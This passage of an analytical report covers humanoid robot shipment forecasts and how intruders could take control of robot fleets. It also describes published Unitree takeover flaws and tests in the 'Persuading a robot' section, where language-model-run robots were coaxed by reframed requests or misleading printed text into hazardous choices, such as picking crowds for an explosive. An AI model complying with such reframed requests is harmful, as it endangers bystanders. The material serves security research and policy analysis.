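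Several hundred robots a week is still a lot for a humanoid maker. AgiBot averaged about 370 a week in the first half of the year, according to Counterpoint. But Tesla keeps most of its robots for internal testing and training, so a count of sales would leave them out.

On the earnings call of 21 October 2026, Musk expected Tesla to start delivering robots to other companies around the end of 2027. Many reports give this date as "the end of next year" or "the end of the year", so the year is easy to get wrong. Most of a line designed for a million robots a year is already in the factory at Fremont, California, but Lambert reports that Musk thought reaching that rate would take at least a year, possibly longer. 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reports that Musk gave the same delivery date at the shareholder meeting on 3 December and expected large-scale production around the fourth quarter of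 2027.

In July 2024, Musk hoped for high production for other companies in 2026. The date has slipped by at least a year in the 27 months since, even though the newer goal is only to start deliveries. If it kept slipping at the same rate, the first outside deliveries would come around the end of 2028. Extrapolating from two points gives weak evidence, but it is a reasonable correction for a forecaster whose dates have repeatedly been too early.

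Musk says Optimus has started slowly because every part of it is new. In a call transcribed by AllMind, he told investors that a company making electric cars could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers, but that for Optimus "there is no supply chain". 易 reports that the robot has about 10,000 parts and that output depends on whichever part is in shortest supply. Tesla's third-quarter report gave no figures for output, orders or revenue to compare with the Fremont line's design capacity of a million robots a year, so that capacity is so far evidence of Tesla's intentions more than of its production.

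### Forecasts against results

Analysts outside the industry have made the opposite mistake about China, forecasting too few sales. In early June 2026, Fortune was still citing Morgan Stanley's forecast of about 28,000 sales there that year. By the end of the month the bank had raised it to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). If Chinese customers bought 78 percent of the 38,000 robots Counterpoint counted up to September, they had already exceeded the original forecast for the whole year.

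The new forecast may turn out slightly high. If fourth-quarter shipments match the third quarter's 16,000, Counterpoint's total for 2026 will be about 54,000 robots. Chinese companies would have made more than 50,000 of them, but Chinese customers would have bought only about 42,000 to 46,000. Whether Morgan Stanley was right could then depend on whether it meant robots made by Chinese companies or robots bought by Chinese customers.

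The table scores the forecasts that are due or nearly due. It also scores three later forecasts (two from Counterpoint and one from IDC) because there is already some evidence for or against them.

| Date | Forecaster | Claim | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2021 | Musk | a working prototype of Optimus | 2022 | right, a prototype walked on stage that September |
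| April 2022 | Musk | production of Optimus, "hopefully" | 2023 | missed |
| July 2024 | Musk | high production for other companies, "hopefully" | 2026 | missed, first deliveries now due in late 2027 |
| early 2025 | Tesla | 5,000 Optimus robots | 2025 | missed, fewer than 800 |
| early 2025 | Tesla | 50,000 Optimus robots | 2026 | out of reach |
| late 2025 | Musk | start of mass production | end of 2026 | partly right, the line is running but far below capacity |
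| January 2026 | Counterpoint | over 100,000 humanoids installed in total | 2027 | likely to come true early, about 57,000 shipped by September 2026 |
| January 2026 | Counterpoint | 72% of the year's installations in logistics, manufacturing and car-making | 2027 | open, about 18% in the first half of 2026 |
| by June 2026 | Morgan Stanley | 28,000 sales in China | 2026 | too low |
| June 2026 | Morgan Stanley | 50,000 sales in China | 2026 | open, close |
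| August 2026 | Counterpoint | over 50,000 shipments worldwide | 2026 | on course |
| August 2026 | SAG | nearly 60,000 shipments worldwide | 2026 | open, SAG had counted 19,100 by June |
| April 2026 | IDC | over 510,000 shipments a year | 2030 | open, IDC has since raised it to over 750,000 |

Musk has been wrong mainly about when a robot would be good enough to mass-produce and sell. Morgan Stanley was wrong about how many people would buy robots that aren't yet very useful. Both errors can happen at once, because a company that waits until its robot can work reliably in a factory will ship late, while one that sells a small robot to theme parks can ship thousands in the meantime.

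### The banks' forecasts for 2030 and beyond

In 2022, Goldman Sachs estimated that the market for humanoids could reach $6 billion in 10 to 15 years. *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024) raised that estimate more than sixfold and quadrupled the bank's forecast of annual shipments in 2035, to 1.4 million. The bank raised its forecasts mainly because AI for robots had improved faster than it expected and the cost of making a humanoid had fallen by about 40 percent in a year, rather than the 15 to 20 percent it had assumed. In its base case, companies ship more than 250,000 humanoids in 2030, almost all for industrial use, and consumers start buying them in large numbers after that.

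In 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast more than a billion humanoids in use by 2050, with annual revenue of about $5 trillion. It assumed slow adoption until the mid-2030s and much faster growth after that. About 90 percent of the robots would do repetitive industrial and commercial work, and the price in rich countries would fall from about $200,000 to $50,000. The forecast therefore depends on someone developing a robot cheap and capable enough to do simple jobs nearly everywhere, which does not exist yet.

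| Forecaster | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldman Sachs (2024) | over 250,000 a year | 1.4 million a year | |
| Morgan Stanley (2025, 2026) | 446,000 a year, China only | | over 1 billion in use |
| SAG (2026) | 500,000 a year | | |
| IDC (2026) | over 750,000 a year | | |
| Omdia (2026) | | about 2.6 million a year | |

According to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), Morgan Stanley's figure for 2030 counts only sales to outside customers and leaves out prototypes, trials and robots that makers keep for themselves. On that basis, none of Tesla's current output would be counted. Morgan Stanley also forecasts that the Chinese market will grow from $2 billion in 2026 to $15 billion in 2030. With sales of 50,000 robots in 2026, the average price would fall only from about $40,000 to $34,000 by 2030, so the bank expects growth to come almost entirely from selling more robots.

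Forecasts in dollars are even looser. The bank RBC puts the "total addressable market" at $9 trillion by 2050 (reported in Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*). That phrase usually means what companies could earn if everyone with a use for the product bought it, so the figure doesn't depend on how many robots are actually sold.

Most of these forecasters benefit from predicting high numbers. Musk told shareholders that Optimus might eventually bring in about 80 percent of Tesla's revenue, and the pay package they approved in 2025 rewards him partly for delivering a million robots. Banks sell research and other services to investors who want to hear about new markets, and nobody will check a forecast for 2050 for decades. Research firms sell reports to the industry they count. These incentives are a reason to give more weight to forecasts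 that come due within a year or two, since a firm that publishes a count every quarter will soon have to explain a bad forecast. The incentives don't make the forecasts wrong, and Morgan Stanley's short-term figure was too low despite them.

### Rodney Brooks and the optimists

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner company iRobot, thinks much of the money going into humanoids will be lost. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that companies are training robots on the wrong data, because videos of people at work don't record what their hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors sensitive to light pressure, and people rely on them constantly, for instance to feel when a match is about to slip. Brooks adds that speech and image recognition succeeded after engineers had spent decades learning to capture sound and pictures in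 a useful form, and that no such tradition exists for touch.

The second part of the case is about safety. A walking humanoid keeps its balance by pumping energy into its legs, and it releases that energy when it falls. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has about eight times the mass, so a full-size humanoid is much more dangerous than a half-size one. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. This fits the sales figures quite well, since most of the robots that companies sell to parks and shops are small.

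In 2018, Brooks also predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030. Tesla's trouble with robot hands is consistent with that. In his 2025 essay, he predicts that in 15 years there will be many robots called humanoids, but most will have wheels, varying numbers of arms, and hands without five fingers. This would be a failure for today's designs but not for general-purpose robots. On a flat floor, a wheeled robot with two grippers and a good control policy would be as easy to redirect as a humanoid with legs.

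Brooks's argument about touch is weaker than it was in 2025. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folds shirts and makes espresso with two-fingered grippers, and robots passed Benjie Holson's household challenges within months. Figure has also put touch sensors in its latest hands, which addresses Brooks's objection but partly concedes that he was right. Still, none of these robots has shown a person's dexterity across many jobs, and Brooks didn't claim that robots would fail at every job. He also has a commercial interest, because he co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots.

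The optimists' argument is partly economic. Costs have fallen faster than Goldman Sachs expected, and a skill that one robot learns can be copied to all the others. Some makers are already profitable. Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times, though it also sells four-legged robots. Such profits are good evidence that customers will pay for today's machines, but much weaker evidence that the machines can replace workers, because universities and events companies buy them for other reasons.

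### More robots without much more work

Counterpoint forecast that the world would have more than 100,000 humanoids by 2027. That will probably prove correct, perhaps well before the end of the year. The firm also forecast that factories, warehouses and car-makers would make up 72 percent of shipments in 2027. Their share would have to rise from about 18 percent, which won't happen if parks and shops keep accounting for most of the growth.

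About 4,000 of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to factories and warehouses. If all of them were working, and each produced 30 to 50 percent of a person's output, as UBTech has reported for suitable jobs, then by a rough calculation they would do the work of 1,200 to 2,000 people per shift. That is at most a tenth of the headline figure of 22,000. If shipments grew tenfold, with the same mix of customers and the same output per robot, the industrial robots would do the work of no more than 20,000 people per shift.

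Some of the demand also comes from collecting data to train robots, both at data-collection centres and at Tesla's planned Optimus Academy, whose 10,000 to 20,000 robots could outnumber the world's shipments in 2025. These robots would add to production figures but generate only training data. If the data led to a good control policy, demand from factories could take over; otherwise, the centres would eventually have enough robots and stop buying.

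UBTech's forecast of its own sales is an early test. 杨 reports that the company raised its guidance for 2026 Walker S shipments to 5,000, from 2,000–3,000. It delivered only about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half, so it would need to deliver about 4,000 in the second half. Because most of its customers are factories, meeting the target would be stronger evidence of industrial demand than shipping another 5,000 half-size robots for shows.

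Forecasts of the number of robots are nevertheless more relevant to what an intruder could do in future than forecasts of revenue or labour saved, because robots that do little today could do more later with a better policy. These forecasts still need adjusting for the robots' size and hands, which a software update can't change, and for robots that will wear out before the better policy arrives.

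### The growth needed to reach 2.6 million a year

Omdia forecasts about 2.6 million shipments in 2035. The annual growth this requires is:

g = (S₂₀₃₅ ÷ S₂₀₂₆)^(1/9) − 1

- g is the growth rate per year.
- S₂₀₃₅ is shipments in 2035, here 2.6 million.
- S₂₀₂₆ is shipments in 2026, here 50,000, the minimum Counterpoint expects.
- 9 is the number of years between them.

Shipments have to grow 52-fold, which is 55 percent a year. Starting from SAG's 60,000 lowers the required rate to 52 percent, so the disagreement over current shipments makes little difference. Reaching Goldman Sachs's 1.4 million would take growth of 45 percent a year.

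Sales of electric cars have grown that fast from a similar starting point. The International Energy Agency counted about 45,000 in 2011 and 3 million in 2020, an increase of 59 percent a year. Annual installations of industrial robots have grown far more slowly, from about 254,000 in 2015 to 542,000 in 2024 by IFR's count, or 9 percent a year. If humanoid shipments grew at 9 percent a year, they would be only a little over 100,000 in 2035.

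Omdia's forecast is therefore possible, but it would require humanoid sales to grow more like those of electric cars than those of the industrial machines humanoids are supposed to complement or replace. Electric cars could do the job of ordinary cars from the day they were sold, and governments subsidised buyers, whereas humanoids cannot yet do most of the jobs their makers have in mind. However, humanoid shipments more than tripled in 2026, so growth could slow considerably and still average 55 percent.

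The shorter-term forecasts imply faster growth. Reaching IDC's forecast of 750,000 shipments in 2030 would take growth of about 97 percent a year from Counterpoint's 50,000, or somewhat less from IDC's own higher count. After that, growth of 28 percent a year would be enough to reach Omdia's figure for 2035.

If shipments grew by a steady 55 percent a year, companies would ship about 7 million humanoids from 2026 through 2035. Even if each robot lasted only five years, about 6.5 million would still be in use at the end of 2035, because most would have been shipped in the previous five years. In the earlier illustration, an intruder who could reach a fifth of all humanoids would gain a million worker-equivalents only if there were about 14 million humanoids, running a much better policy than today's. If shipments followed Omdia's forecast and then kept growing at the same rate, the total shipped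 would pass 14 million in 2037.

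## Security research on who can take control of a robot fleet

The estimates of retaskable capacity were based on a guess that an intruder could reach a fifth of the world's humanoids. That share doesn't depend on how skilled the robots are, because even if a humanoid could do a new job perfectly, someone would still have to change its instructions or software. Since 2025, security researchers have taken over several models that anyone can buy. Their work gives some idea of how hard it is to get such access, though they have tested only a few robots at a time.

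### Who can change what a robot does

| Who | What they can change | On which robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maker | firmware (a device's built-in software), the movement controller and often the policy, through updates | every robot of its make that accepts updates |
| Owner | instructions, workflows, tools and the power supply | the robots they own |
| Cloud provider | any model that runs on its servers | every robot that uses the model |
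| Intruder | whatever their victim can change | the same robots as their victim |

A maker can already send software to its robots without breaking in. An intruder would therefore gain much more from access to the maker's update system than from a single owner's account. Someone who got into GXO's account for Arc, Agility's fleet software, might send Digits to the wrong conveyor, while someone who controlled Agility's update system could change the policy on Digits everywhere.

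A cloud provider can redirect a robot without installing anything on it if the robot sends camera images to the provider's server and receives movement commands back. Whoever controls that server can direct the robot until somebody cuts the connection.

### Unitree's robots

In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless feature that connects Unitree robots to Wi-Fi. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), anyone within Bluetooth range could use it to take complete control of two humanoids, the G1 and H1, and two four-legged robots, the Go2 and B2. To the magazine's knowledge, this was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

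One flaw affected different Unitree robots because they share firmware. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, traces the firmware of all Unitree models to a single codebase. It rates the flaw's severity as high, at 7.3 out of 10.

Makris and Finisterre warned that an attack using the flaw could spread by itself, because a hijacked robot could find other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and take them over. Makris added that an intruder could secretly stop a robot from installing new firmware. A later fix might then not reach robots that had already been hijacked.

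The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025 and went public after the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out "in the near future". But almost a year later, attackers could still get into the G1 through Bluetooth.

In August 2026, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed two more ways to take full control of the G1 EDU, one of which began over Bluetooth. That route also relied on a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, which Unitree fixed on its own servers in July, so owners didn't have to install anything. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company paid Laflamme $5,000 and that he called working with it close to ideal.

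The flaws in the robot itself are harder to fix. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) found no guidance from Unitree identifying a firmware version free of either flaw. Laflamme wrote that an intruder could use a G1 to spy on people, switch off its collision detection or replace its onboard AI models. Only replacing the models would give the robot new skills.

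In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another flaw, in some versions of the Go2's software. It was rated critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and no attackers were known to have used it. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a round-up from 4 December, also covers flaws in Shark robot vacuums and a military-style robot dog, and notes that some of the week's flaws still had no fix.

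Unitree's security record may look worse than its competitors' partly because researchers can buy its robots. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot-security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers focus on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A G1 costs about $20,000, while Tesla doesn't yet sell Optimus. The lack of a published takeover of Optimus is therefore weak evidence that it is secure.

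### From two robots to a fleet

Laflamme tested robot-to-robot spread on only two G1s, in the same room. The demonstration attack that Makris and Finisterre published only restarted a robot. These tests show that an intruder can take over a G1 and use it to reach another, but not how far an attack would spread among robots in ordinary use.

Bluetooth's short range seriously limits how far an attack could spread. Many G1s are in universities and research laboratories, and an attack that reached a laboratory with one robot would stop there unless somebody carried or walked the robot to another site. A campus with 20 G1s would be a better target, but under the earlier assumptions about skill, speed and working hours, 20 humanoids would do the work of about three people.

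Unitree had built roughly 18,000 humanoids by August 2026, about a third of the world's total. An intruder who controlled all of them would have about 2,400 worker-equivalents, on the same assumptions. This is an upper limit for one make, since some of the robots will be broken, switched off or out of reach.

Attacks over the internet don't have the same limit on range. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a flaw from early 2026 that gave outsiders access to thousands of consumer robots in homes around the world, reportedly as many as 7,000. The flaw exposed camera feeds, sound and maps of the homes. This is good evidence that one flaw can expose thousands of scattered robots, but the exposed data was more useful for spying than for physical work.

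Nobody has reported an intruder using a fleet of humanoids for coordinated physical work, let alone a fleet from several makers. This is only mildly reassuring, because today's humanoids can do so little unaided that a criminal would have little reason to try.

### Persuading a robot to do harm

Someone who can talk to a robot may be able to misuse it without hacking it. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, June 2026) describes tests of robots run by language models. The robots refused blunt orders to hurt people, but researchers got them to do hazardous things by presenting the requests differently. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as good places for an explosive device. The trial was more a test of whether the robot would refuse than of its physical skill, because choosing a place is far easier than putting a device there.

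Barez gives no success rates and doesn't compare older models with newer ones, so the article doesn't show whether newer models are harder to persuade.

People who can't give a robot orders may still be able to influence it. Alt and colleagues describe trials with real robots in which misleading text on posters and bags got past safety mechanisms designed for language. The text worked in different lighting and from different angles. But it can affect a robot only if the robot sees it, so it is a poor way to direct hours of work.

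Better refusals would stop some misuse, but only by people who give instructions through the robot's own language model. An intruder with full control of the robot could send commands from a different model, or send movements straight to the controller, which can't detect their purpose. Barez gives the example of pouring from a kettle, where the movement is the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

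Barez therefore wants protections that work even when the AI is wrong, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. An intruder would find these harder to get around than the AI's refusal, if no software on the robot could switch them off.

### RAND's restrictions and their cost

Vermeer and colleagues suggest several restrictions that policymakers could apply to some robots and settings. One is to allow software updates only while a robot is at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. This would be little inconvenience to most owners of humanoids, because the robots have to charge every few hours. It would make it harder for somebody nearby to install software wirelessly. But the station would still deliver whatever the maker's update system sent, so the rule would not stop a hostile maker or an intruder inside that system. It also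 wouldn't cover a model that runs on a server, which the provider can change without updating the robot.

RAND also proposes that robots ignore wireless signals from anyone but authorised controllers. This works only if the robot properly checks who is sending them. In 2025, Unitree's robots checked who was connecting to them, but the check was easy to pass.

A strict version of this rule would also make it hard to run a large model on a remote computer, as many developers do now. Developers could instead put a more powerful computer in the robot, but RAND wants to limit onboard computing too. An owner who followed both rules strictly would have to use small models, which may be less capable.

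For remote shutdown, RAND proposes that a malfunctioning or hijacked robot should first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then move to a safe place and stop. But Alt and colleagues point out that a permanent network connection to a fleet is itself a security risk. An intruder who took over the shutdown system could stop every robot, though that would usually do less harm than controlling what the robots do.

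Humanoids are also harder to stop safely than wheeled robots, which can cut power to their motors on a flat floor. A humanoid that loses power while standing will fall over. To sit down safely, it needs a working movement controller, which an intruder may have replaced.

The remaining restrictions limit what a robot can physically do. RAND suggests caps on speed, force and range of motion for some jobs, and hardware no more capable than the job requires. A cap that exists only in software is weak protection, since an intruder with full control could remove it. Weaker motors or simpler hands would give much better protection, because a remote intruder can't replace them.

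Those limits would also take away much of what the buyer is paying for. A warehouse whose robots were only strong enough to lift bins would have to buy new ones to unload heavier goods. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that few, if any, comprehensive restrictions on combinations of capabilities would avoid harming economic competitiveness. They would tighten the rules mainly for sensitive places and the most capable robots.

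Interchangeable tools could ease the trade-off. An owner of Digit 5 could fit a paddle for moving bins and keep the five-fingered hands in a locked cupboard. The robot would still be general-purpose for its owner, but a remote intruder could use only the paddle.

### Laws on foreign-made robots

The main American measure of 2026 restricts robots by where they were made. On 28 July, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment it considers a national security risk. New models on the list can't get the authorisation they need for import or sale. In its security finding, the government warned that hostile actors could use data from such robots to "remotely commandeer" them, and cited the 2025 Unitree flaw as evidence.

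The FCC named no country, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that most observers think the target is China, whose companies make most of the world's humanoids. China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate, according to ChinaTechNews' *China fumes as US moves to restrict foreign-made robots, power inverters* (2026).

The definition covers mobile robots above 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) that have sensors, a network connection and software for functions such as navigation or remote control. K&L Gates points out that it includes robot vacuums but excludes fixed industrial arms. Coverage doesn't depend on whether a robot has hands. The FCC could therefore bar a new foreign robot vacuum while allowing a fixed foreign arm that runs a general policy and can fold shirts or make coffee.

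The measure also lets owners keep using their existing robots and companies keep importing and selling models that the FCC has already authorised. A separate FCC waiver allows those models to receive software updates, including security fixes, until at least January 2029. Ending updates would have left known flaws unfixed, but a maker could also use updates to redirect its robots.

Makers can apply to the Department of War for an exemption. They have to commit to moving production to the United States, according to Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026), another law firm's briefing. The ban also doesn't apply to a robot if American components make up more than 65 percent of its value. Neither route mainly tests security, and an American-made robot with a flaw like Unitree's would not be banned under this measure.

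The FCC's action doesn't restrict purchases by federal agencies, but some bills in Congress would. The American Security Robotics Act would stop the government from buying or operating ground robots made by foreign adversaries, specifically China (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Schumer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans’ Data from Foreign Adversaries*, 2026). The GUARD Act, announced in June, would require the government to review robots from adversary countries and would ban imports of any it judged a threat (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Obernolte, McClellan Introduce Legislation to Ban Dangerous Chinese Robots*, 2026). The South China Morning Post reported that lawmakers had put parts of the GUARD Act into a defence bill, where they would apply only to military purchases.

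Safety standards cover collisions more thoroughly than hijacking. According to Alt and colleagues, existing standards are designed to prevent impacts with dangerous force, so most jobs in which a robot has to touch things require a fence or similar equipment. The EU's AI Act classifies most advanced uses of AI in robots as high-risk and sets cybersecurity requirements for them, but Alt and colleagues think there are no good technical ways to meet those requirements yet. The fences also limit where a hijacked robot can go, but that protection will shrink as companies introduce robots designed to work alongside people, as Agility is doing with Digit 5.
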